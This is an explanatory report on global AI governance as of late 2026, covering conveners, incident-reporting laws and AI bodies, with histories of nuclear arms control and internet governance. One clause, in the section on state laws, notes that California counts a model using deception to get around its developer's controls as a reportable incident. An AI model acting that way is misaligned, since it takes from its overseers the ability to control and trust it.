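# Global AI governance by states, companies and universities, and the United Nations and World Economic Forum as conveners

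## Who takes part in governing AI across borders

Global governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of laws, agreements, standards and working practices through which governments, companies, researchers and others manage the technology across national borders. Nobody is in overall charge. The United Nations (UN) cannot license or forbid an AI model, and a national law mostly applies only to companies that do business in that country.

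"Governance" is a broader term than "government". Most writers start from the definition in *Our Global Neighborhood*, which the Commission on Global Governance, a group of public figures, published in 1995. It covers all the ways that "individuals and institutions, public and private" manage their common affairs, from regimes with powers of enforcement to informal understandings. The Commission added that none of this implied a world government. Koenig-Archibugi (2019), in *Global governance*, stresses that there is no central authority, so any problems that get solved are solved through dealings among many actors with different interests and different amounts of power. The World Economic Forum (the Forum), a Swiss foundation funded mostly by its member and partner companies, uses the word more narrowly. Its *Global Cooperation* (2016) applies the word to laws and standards for the global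 community and to the way transnational bodies, governments and corporations implement them. All three definitions include companies, but none settles how much say companies should have.

In a multilateral body, only governments decide, usually with one vote or a veto each. A multi-stakeholder body also includes companies, researchers and civil society (charities, unions, campaign groups), with or without a vote. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Multistakeholderism* (2019) distinguishes an "ancillary" format, in which an intergovernmental organisation consults outsiders but governments still decide, from an "executive" format, in which the mixed body decides. The UN's work on AI is almost all ancillary. For example, anyone could send a paper to its Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), but only states could vote on the resolution that created it.

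States and companies are legally required to follow binding law, while a voluntary commitment is a public pledge that no court can enforce as such. In practice, the distinction is not always clear. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union (EU), opened the first binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Twenty states and the EU have signed it, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). But a signature only signals an intention to join, and the treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, before it takes effect, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only the EU's ratification, so the treaty was not yet in force.

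Company pledges can become legally binding. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, requires each large developer to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the company must then keep the promises in its framework or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The risk of fines also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

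### What each group brings

Governments can fine a company, bar it from a market, or refuse an export licence for the advanced chips used to train and run AI. They also fund AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models and study their risks. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that states still play the defining role in AI governance, while companies, campaigners and academics try to influence the discussion.

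States seem to write the agreements on AI, but they have less say over what AI systems do. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) acknowledges that states have formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and firms, but notes that a handful of private companies decide what frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) gets built, how fast, with what protections and when it is released. Power is also uneven among states. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven countries, the members of the G7 group of rich democracies, had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while at least a hundred had joined none.

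Companies bring the models, the compute, much of the data and inside knowledge of what goes wrong. A developer can see a failure in its own logs long before a regulator hears of it. Six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with no connection to the World Economic Forum. Chesterman writes that technology companies increasingly accept the idea of regulation but oppose any specific proposal.

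Universities have expertise and a claim to independence, so conveners like to include professors. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. The claim to independence has limits, because few universities can afford to train a frontier model and outside researchers often need a company's permission to look inside one. Some academics also work for the bodies they write about. Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, discloses that he was principal researcher for the UN's AI advisory body while it drafted its 2024 report.

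Civil society groups speak for people who are affected by AI but have no seat of their own, such as workers, patients and anyone a system has wrongly flagged. Their claim to represent others is the hardest to check, because those people seldom chose them. The Transnational Institute's *Multistakeholderism* (2019), a critical workshop report, traces the difficulty to the word "stakeholder", which has no agreed definition. There is also no agreed way of choosing stakeholders, and in practice whoever sends the invitations chooses them.

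### What a convener controls

A convener brings the parties together, decides whom to invite, and sets the agenda. It has no power to bind them, but it has real influence at five points.

Conveners shape a meeting first by choosing its subject. Britain called its 2023 summit at Bletchley Park an AI Safety Summit, and safety institutes followed on several continents. The 2025 meeting took "AI Action" as its title, and Chesterman reports that many who attended found it closer to a trade show than to a forum on managing AI. For the Dialogue's first session, in Geneva in July 2026, the United Nations (2026) set four themes: opportunities and implications, AI divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. A government with a different concern had to fit it under one of those themes or raise it informally outside the sessions.

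Conveners also decide whom to invite. A smaller group can agree more easily, but the result is less representative. Wider participation produces more input than a meeting can easily handle. The Dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions, which the organisers had to reduce to a two-day programme.

Whoever writes the first draft sets the default text, and every other party must use up time and goodwill to change it. At the UN, a pair of ambassadors often does the drafting. At the Dialogue's launch in New York, UN Secretary-General António Guterres thanked the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain for their leadership as co-facilitators.

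Four UN offices share the secretariat's work for the Dialogue. Between meetings, they keep the files, brief the chairs and remember past discussions. Staff usually stay longer than delegates, so a small country without its own AI specialists may depend heavily on what the secretariat tells it.

Last, the convener publishes a version of what the participants agreed. The World Economic Forum's AI Global Alliance has 603 members from more than 500 organisations. It published seven reports in the first half of 2026, mostly on how to adopt AI and use it to compete, according to the Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance*.

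Several of these powers operate together in the network of national AI safety institutes. In December 2025 the American institute, CAISI, hosted the network in San Diego. After that meeting the members removed the word "safety" from the network's name, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), then wrote that the meeting's preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including its draft guidance on benchmark tests, and that CAISI would continue advocating for US interests in the network. NIST has reason to overstate CAISI's influence, but UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes the network's first joint guidance as building on a NIST publication. The American draft may simply have been the best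 one available, though much of a host's advantage comes from having a draft ready before the meeting.

A convener cannot make anyone come, pay or comply. Chesterman recalls that when governments discussed AI at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, there was no appetite or money for an ambitious new institution.

### One rule, from proposal to law

A hypothetical example shows how these powers combine. A university researcher proposes that any developer whose model causes serious harm, or nearly does, must report it to a public authority within 72 hours, and that the authority must publish the report.

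At this stage, the idea can fail from neglect, without anyone vetoing it. Companies hold the records that would show how often models fail, so the researcher struggles to prove that the problem is common, and a funder or conference organiser can pass over the paper without giving a reason.

Suppose several developers like the idea enough to try it, but their lawyers fear that a written admission of failure will turn up in a lawsuit. The companies therefore agree to report only to one another and publish nothing. They still share near misses among themselves, but the outside authority and the public no longer receive the reports. Any company can stay out, and any member can quietly share less than it knows.

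In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that companies should generally report near misses through voluntary channels like this one, because a broad legal duty would bury the serious reports and discourage companies from passing on early warnings. It also asks lawmakers to write their definitions with input from those who will have to report. The argument about overload is reasonable, but it also suits the companies making it, and outsiders without access to the shared reports have no good way to judge how strong it is.

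In the invented case, a government hosting a summit takes up the idea, though it could have ended the matter there by leaving it off the agenda. The host's draft reads "developers will report serious incidents to governments within 72 hours". Summit texts usually need everyone's consent, so a single reluctant delegation can get the deadline removed, and a company can decline to sign. The final pledge is to "work towards timely sharing of information on serious incidents, where appropriate". Governments are again among the recipients, but each signatory decides what is timely and appropriate.

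A national legislature can restore enforcement by setting a deadline and attaching a fine. Legislating also gives committee chairs, a president or governor with a veto, and later the courts a chance to block the rules. California's governor, for example, vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed its successor in September 2025 (Gluck, 2025, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). New York's governor made her approval conditional on an amendment, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' notes, reports that earlier versions of the New York bill had fines starting at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The negotiated text reduced these to $1 million and $3 million.

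These statutes only partly match the researcher's four parts. All of them include the outside authority. New York and Illinois, whose laws take effect in January 2027, keep the 72-hour deadline, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The laws leave out most near misses, though California does count a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls. They depart furthest from the researcher's four parts on publication. California and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), and the public gets anonymised annual summaries instead. KPMG adds that it is unclear whether the federal government will challenge the state laws, so federal action may yet undo them.

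Refusing to sign a code of practice matters less when a law backs it. Meta declined to sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI, which sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. METR notes that a company that doesn't sign must still show by other adequate means that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Even under a strong law like this, however, reports go to only one government. To share them with another government, states must negotiate a separate agreement, called an incident channel.

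### The main bodies in December 2026

The entry rules of AI governance bodies tend to be related to their priorities. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, coded fifteen AI governance bodies and instruments by their entry rules and stated priorities. Those that admit members on the basis of shared values lean towards rights and safety, while those open to every state give more weight to sovereignty and economic development. This is only a rough pattern, since the sample is small and hand-picked.

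The coding dates from a month before China and 28 other states signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres told the conference there that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Few of the bodies below have both a wide membership and any power to make binding rules.

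| Body | Members | Convener | Can it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Dialogue | All UN member states; others take part without a vote | UN | No |
| The Panel | 40 experts | UN | No; it publishes assessments |
| UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics | UNESCO member states | UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency | No |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 20 states and the EU have signed | Council of Europe | Yes, once in force; one of five ratifications by October |
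| EU AI Act | 27 EU states | European Commission | Yes, including foreign companies that sell in the EU |
| OECD AI Principles and Global Partnership on AI | Mostly advanced economies | OECD, a club of mainly rich states | No |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | G7 governments | The G7's yearly presidency | No |
| AI summits (next in Geneva, 2027) | Governments and companies that the host invites | Host government | No; pledges only |
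| Network of AI safety institutes, now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Nine countries and the EU | UK as coordinator | No; guidance only |
| WAICO | 29 founding states | China | No such power among the aims announced in July |
| AI Global Alliance | 603 members from over 500 organisations | The Forum | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six companies | Its members | No; sharing is voluntary |

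## How nuclear weapons came under partial control, 1945–1997

In June 1946 the United States proposed a nuclear body with far more power than any AI body now open to every state. It would have controlled the world's uranium and run the most dangerous plants itself. The proposal failed within a year, and over the next five decades governments settled for an inspection agency, a treaty with unequal terms, export rules among suppliers and a series of agreements between Washington and Moscow.

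### The plan to own the dangerous plants

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official at the US State Department, asked five consultants how countries might jointly control atomic energy. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power producer. Robert Oppenheimer, a physicist, had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The other three were executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric. Monsanto and General Electric had both been government contractors on the wartime bomb project.

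In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) say they first considered, as most people did, a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors. After seven weeks they had agreed unanimously that inspection alone would not work. A reactor or a uranium-enrichment plant operates in much the same way whether its product is for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess the owner's intentions. They cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant of the kind then in use would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as accounts, and they doubted that able scientists would want such a job. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind, and could hardly search for "a factory of whose principle of design and operation one has never heard".

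The consultants' alternative was an Atomic Development Authority under the UN. It alone would mine uranium, enrich it, make plutonium (the other bomb material, which forms inside reactors) and study atomic explosives. This would make violations much easier to detect, because anyone else's uranium mine would be a violation whatever its purpose. They thought the job was manageable because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits occur only in unusual geological conditions.

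Countries and companies would keep the activities that the consultants considered safe, such as medical tracers, small research reactors and some power reactors, under licence from the Authority. The larger reactors would run on "denatured" fuel, treated to make it hard to use in a bomb. Experts at the time believed this was possible, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a historical study written with AI in mind, that such denaturing is not technically possible.

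The Authority would have had no significant army, and the consultants accepted that a government could seize the plants on its own territory. They therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that a country that seized its share would not gain much of a lead over others with similar facilities within their borders. This would also have placed bomb-capable plants in countries that had none.

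The United States would have given up its advantages in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped rival up to a year of a five-year bomb programme. The committee and the consultants set no date for the United States to stop making bombs, leaving that decision to later negotiation and to the president and Congress.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

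President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal at the UN Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress trusted him, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. In his speech of 14 June (full text in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), Baruch kept the Authority but asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, where the consultants had wanted ownership. Zaidi and Dafoe read this change as a way of leaving mining and refining to private industry.

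Baruch's larger change was to call for swift and certain penalties, and for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to give up their veto over them. He argued that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, too soon for a long debate in the Council. Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes automatic punishment as going much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. Delegates were polite about the speech in public, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

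Some Americans also thought the clause was pointless. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, argued that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they liked, even with war, whatever the Council's voting rules were. He also objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Washington wanted it to give up both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this sequence to Baruch and call it a hidden American veto. But the consultants had also put control of raw materials first, so the problem predated Baruch.

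Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko replied with the three-page *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). It reversed the order of the American plan. Governments would ban atomic weapons first and destroy existing ones, which only the United States had, within three months. In July Gromyko told a closed meeting that no inspection could guarantee peace and that the Americans greatly exaggerated its importance, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*.

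Soviet diplomats soon found this position hard to defend. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, describes cables from Stalin's files. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification. In November the foreign minister, Molotov, proposed permanent international inspection bodies, and Stalin approved.

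By the end of 1946 the two sides looked close. The Commission adopted the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in the *New York Herald Tribune* article *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, described the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement left. Gromyko even accepted that inspection bodies could take day-to-day decisions by majority. But the plan still needed the Security Council's approval, and the Soviet Union could block it there. The US Energy Department's history, OSTI's *International Control*, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

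The Soviet cables suggest that agreement was never close. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, and Holloway thinks the Soviet counter-proposals were meant to deny the Americans a political advantage. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman would not give up his. This recollection is late and comes from a book by Gromyko's son, but it fits the timing of the programme. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" and doubt that better diplomacy would have prevented it. They stress that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed secrets that Moscow believed it needed to survive, a trade-off that has troubled arms control ever since.

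American officials also felt little urgency. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought that the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the good uranium ore to catch up soon. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, the world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

### The Agency, the treaty and the suppliers

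In his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an international agency. Governments would keep their own reactors and mines, and the agency would help them use nuclear energy and check that they did not misuse it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into being in 1957, with its headquarters in Vienna. Its board can report a violator to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies.

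At first the IAEA inspected only what governments chose to submit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, greatly expanded its work. Under the treaty, the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must not help others get them. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspection. In exchange, they get a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear states will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

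Like the treaty, the inspections treat countries unequally. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*, a country with a comprehensive agreement must submit to inspection all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The five nuclear states have voluntary-offer agreements, under which each government lists the facilities it is willing to open and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. India called the treaty discriminatory and never joined, and neither did Pakistan or Israel. Inspectors see only particular items in these three countries.

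Even a comprehensive agreement allows a government to withdraw material from inspection for military uses other than weapons, such as submarine reactors. Safeguards also do not apply to uranium in mines and ore-processing plants, where the 1946 consultants wanted control to begin.

Exporters filled part of the gap. In 1971 a group of NPT members began meeting under Claude Zangger of Switzerland to write a "trigger list" of equipment and materials that they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters, including France, which had not yet joined the NPT, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines, public since 1978, added physical protection and special caution over enrichment technology. A second part now covers dual-use goods, which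 have both industrial and nuclear uses. The IAEA belongs to neither group, and both depend on each government's export licensing. Developing countries, which had no part in writing the lists, have complained that the suppliers restrict technology the NPT promised them.

### The hotline, the superpower treaties and Pugwash

None of these arrangements limited the American and Soviet arsenals. The two governments dealt with those directly, starting with better communications. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, diplomatic messages took so long to encode, send and translate that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev broadcast a crucial reply over the radio. In June 1963 the two sides agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between their capitals. They chose text over voice to give the reader time to translate accurately and think. Leaders first used the link in a crisis during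 the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, partly to explain what their fleets were doing. The two sides could agree on the hotline so quickly partly because it required neither to give up weapons or admit inspectors.

A treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water followed in August 1963. In 1972 the two governments froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers and, in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, restricted defences against missiles. They verified these limits mostly by satellite and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. This worked because the limits applied to large objects, such as silos and submarines, that cameras could count from space. Warheads are small and easy to hide, so negotiators largely avoided counting them directly.

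On-site inspection came much later, once Mikhail Gorbachev was willing to open Soviet bases. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 ground-launched missiles between them while inspectors from the other side watched. A 1991 treaty capped each side at 6,000 long-range warheads under agreed counting rules.

Scientists had some part in bringing nuclear weapons under partial control. In July 1957, 22 of them from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, as guests of the industrialist Cyrus Eaton. The Pugwash conferences became regular, private meetings, and they shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of their founders. Their effect on policy is harder to show. The best evidence concerns underground tests, which are hard to distinguish from earthquakes. At a Pugwash meeting in September 1962, American and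 Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, and that December Khrushchev offered to accept three on Soviet soil. The governments still could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow, so the 1963 test ban treaty left underground tests out.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Soviet scientists also took home the argument that missile defences push the other side to build more missiles. Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin rejected that argument in 1967, but his government signed the 1972 treaty. The timing is consistent with the scientists having had some influence, but Moscow had other motives, including the cost of its own defences and the prospect of better American ones. Soviet participants also travelled only with their government's permission. Pugwash probably helped most by having a detailed proposal ready when leaders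 wanted one.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

IAEA safeguards work like a financial audit backed by physical checks. A government first declares the design of each facility, ideally before any nuclear material arrives, and reports how much material it holds. Operators divide their plants into accounting zones and record everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors compare those records with the government's reports, then count, weigh and sample the material. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a container or moved its contents. The checks are also designed to detect cheating, such as replacing fuel with dummies or borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors leave.

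The basic unit is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or an amount of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235. The figures allow for losses in manufacturing, so they differ from the smallest mass that can sustain a chain reaction. Critics think they are too high, since the Nagasaki bomb used only about 6 kg of plutonium.

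How often inspectors need to visit depends partly on how quickly a government could turn stolen material into bomb parts. The IAEA's estimates are:

| Starting material | Time to make metal bomb components |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Their pure compounds, such as plutonium oxide | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
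| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months |

These times assume that the necessary plants already exist and that the government has practised with substitute materials.

At a site that handles sealed items, such as fuel rods, the count should match the books exactly. Plants that process powders and liquids never match exactly, because material sticks to pipes and every measurement has some error. The Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* gives the equation for the gap:

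MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

MUF is the material unaccounted for, PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock measured at the end. The part in brackets is what the plant should have according to its books.

A hypothetical plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 950 kg. It should then have 450 kg, but its staff measure 447 kg.

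MUF = (400 + 1,000 − 950) − 447 = 3 kg

Whether the missing 3 kg matters depends on how accurately the plant measures. If each of the four figures has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2%, those standard deviations are about 0.8, 2.0, 1.9 and 0.9 kg. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 3 kg here, so a gap of 3 kg would not be unusual.

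The same measurement error can also hide a theft. If inspectors raise an alarm only at three standard deviations, to avoid accusing honest operators, the threshold is 9 kg, more than a significant quantity. Someone who removed 8 kg over the year would trigger it only a little over a third of the time.

Monthly balances reduce the uncertainty, because most of it comes from material passing through the plant, and only a twelfth of the year's material passes through in a month. The combined error falls to about 1.2 kg and the threshold to about 3.5 kg, so a sudden loss of 8 kg would stand out. But a thief who took 0.7 kg each month would still stay under the monthly threshold, and the plant would have to stop and measure its stock 12 times a year. Seals and cameras are therefore essential at large plants, where accounting alone cannot show whether material has been stolen.

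### Iraq's hidden programme and the Additional Protocol

These safeguards check material that a government has declared. Iraq had joined the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, without reporting any diversion. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council found a large secret weapons programme. Some of it was at sites Iraq had never declared, and some was at Tuwaitha, in buildings earlier inspectors had not visited. Iraq was enriching uranium partly with electromagnets, a method the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Few foreign analysts had expected anyone to revive it.

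The IAEA had mostly been checking whether declarations were correct, and it now needed to know whether they were complete. In 1993 it began a reform called Programme 93+2. It divided the proposals into steps it could take under existing agreements and steps that required new legal powers from governments. The second group became the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

A country that adopts the protocol has to report on much more than its stocks of nuclear material, including uranium mines and ore plants, related research and the manufacture of key equipment. Inspectors get access to more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of enriched uranium or plutonium. If they find no sign of hidden activity anywhere in the country, the agency can conclude that all of the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first reached that conclusion in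 1999. Such a country may get fewer routine inspections at some sites, which gives governments a reason to accept the protocol. But signing is voluntary, and a government that is hiding nuclear activity has good reason to refuse.

### Successes, holdouts and North Korea

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In 1997 the number was about eight: the five recognised by the NPT, plus Israel, India and Pakistan, which had weapons or could quickly assemble them. South Africa had built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia by the end of 1996.

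The treaty and its inspections only partly explain why more countries did not build nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons work. The treaty gave such pressure a legal basis, and inspections gave neighbours some assurance that they were not falling behind. The treaty did much less to restrain the countries that already had nuclear weapons, which still had tens of thousands of warheads in 1997, nearly three decades after promising to negotiate towards disarmament.

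The failure in North Korea was different because inspectors caught the violation. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. That year it declared that it had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in a single operation. Chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples pointed to several operations, and so probably to more plutonium than North Korea had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty.

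The Security Council responded in May by asking North Korea to reconsider. China, which could have vetoed anything stronger, abstained. The United States then negotiated directly, and in 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted until 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment. North Korea declared its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after the test.

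## From internet governance to the first AI coalitions, 1998–2022

Governments made the nuclear agreements among themselves, but the United States took almost the opposite approach to the internet. In 1998 it began handing the management of internet names to a private non-profit company, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), and wanted no government official to have a vote on the board. The founders of the first AI coalitions copied parts of this multi-stakeholder model, but the coalitions never had ICANN's practical power over the companies it deals with.

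### How ICANN came to manage internet names

Computers on the internet find each other by number. The domain name system translates names such as un.org into those numbers. The system depends on one master list, called the root, which records endings such as .org and .fr and who runs them. If network operators used rival lists, the same name could lead to different places.

From the early 1970s, computer scientist Jon Postel kept the lists of names and numbers, mostly under contracts with the US military's research agency. A private company, Network Solutions, later registered all names ending in .com, .org and .net. By the late 1990s, customers wanted competition, trademark owners were fighting people who had registered their brands, and a growing share of users lived outside the United States.

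Engineers tried to fix this first, with a plan for seven new domain endings and a council to oversee them, which 80 organisations signed in May 1997. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Timeline of Key DNS Events*, opponents worried about concentrating so much power in a non-governmental body. Businesses also complained that engineers had dominated the process.

The US government then took over the redesign through NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. NTIA's policy statement, *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), called for a private company because it would probably be more flexible than a government and could move fast enough to keep up with the internet. To stop any one group from taking control of the company, NTIA wanted a board balanced among engineers, name registries, internet providers and users. The board would publish reasons for its decisions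 and perhaps require supermajority votes, and governments could advise. Only a few commenters on the draft wanted the UN in charge. Most of those who disliked the proposed board asked for more seats for their own group, and NTIA admitted it was probably impossible to satisfy everyone.

ICANN signed its agreement with the Commerce Department in November 1998. Companies that run domain endings such as .com, or sell names under them, must sign contracts with ICANN and pay it fees. The fees give ICANN a steady income, and it can penalize companies that break the rules by ending their contracts. Until 2016, however, the Commerce Department had to approve every change to the root.

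### The Tunis definition and the Internet Governance Forum

Many governments resented that American role and raised it at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Between the two meetings, the Working Group on Internet Governance (2005), set up by the UN Secretary-General, met four times to prepare for the negotiations and draft a definition of internet governance.

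Governments adopted a definition of internet governance in the World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005). It defines internet governance as the shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes that shape how the internet develops and how people use it. Governments, the private sector and civil society develop and apply them "in their respective roles".

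Those last four words left room for disagreement. Under the Agenda, authority over public policy is the sovereign right of states. Companies have an important role in technical and economic matters, and civil society contributes "especially at community level". Governments also called for "enhanced cooperation" to let them all act on an equal footing, but they agreed to stay out of day-to-day technical operations, so ICANN kept its role. Governments never settled what enhanced cooperation required, and a UN working group on the question ended in 2018 without agreement.

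They did agree to create the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting open to governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. It can discuss almost any internet policy and make recommendations, but it has no oversight powers and its conclusions are not binding. It first met in Athens in 2006, and for most of its history it has depended on donations.

In December 2025 governments made the Internet Governance Forum permanent through the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* and asked the Secretary-General to propose stable funding. They also welcomed the forum's more than 170 national, regional and youth versions. The Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* called the vote a significant victory. But Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*, a record of the General Assembly meeting, notes that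 several delegations had significant reservations and that governments still disagreed about sovereignty. After twenty years, the forum has wide support partly because it cannot impose anything on governments or companies.

### The arguments for and against the model

Supporters make three main claims for the multi-stakeholder model. The simplest is that the people who run a system know things about it that officials don't. This is hard to dispute for internet names, where engineers wrote the protocols and about a dozen separate organisations operate the root servers.

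They also say private bodies are faster. ICANN's record on speed is mixed, because consulting everyone takes time whether or not governments are in charge. It approved a handful of new domain name endings in 2000, but began policy work on a much wider expansion in late 2005 and did not take applications until January 2012.

The claim about consent seems the most important. No government could have ordered network operators worldwide to use one root. They use it because anyone who chose a different one would risk losing contact with the rest of the internet, and they are more likely to accept changes that they helped to write. This argument is much weaker for AI, because a developer that ignores a shared principle on fairness can still sell a working model.

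Critics object that companies get a say in public decisions even though voters did not choose them and their managers answer to shareholders. One reply is that many governments at the UN were not freely elected either. Another is that companies will lobby in any case, and an open meeting at least lets others hear what they ask for. I don't think either reply fully answers the critics, because public meetings don't replace private lobbying, and large companies can afford to send someone to every session while a small charity cannot.

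Accountability is the other weak point, because it is less clear who can remove ICANN's board than who can remove an elected government. NTIA had wanted an elected board, with competition law and the courts as a further check. In 2000 ICANN let internet users elect five directors online, but it abandoned direct elections in its 2002 reforms.

The legal check has worked at least once. In 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell the non-profit registry that runs .org to a private equity firm. Charities protested, California's attorney general urged ICANN to reject the sale, and ICANN blocked it in April 2020. Because ICANN is a California non-profit, the official best placed to check this global body was the state's attorney general, who answered only to California voters.

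### The Partnership on AI

Five technology companies started the first large AI coalition, the Partnership on AI. They announced it in September 2016, as Parloff reported in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* (2016), and Apple soon joined them. Six directors from charities, universities and foundations joined the board in 2017, according to Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The partnership aimed to develop good practice, inform the public and provide a place for discussion.

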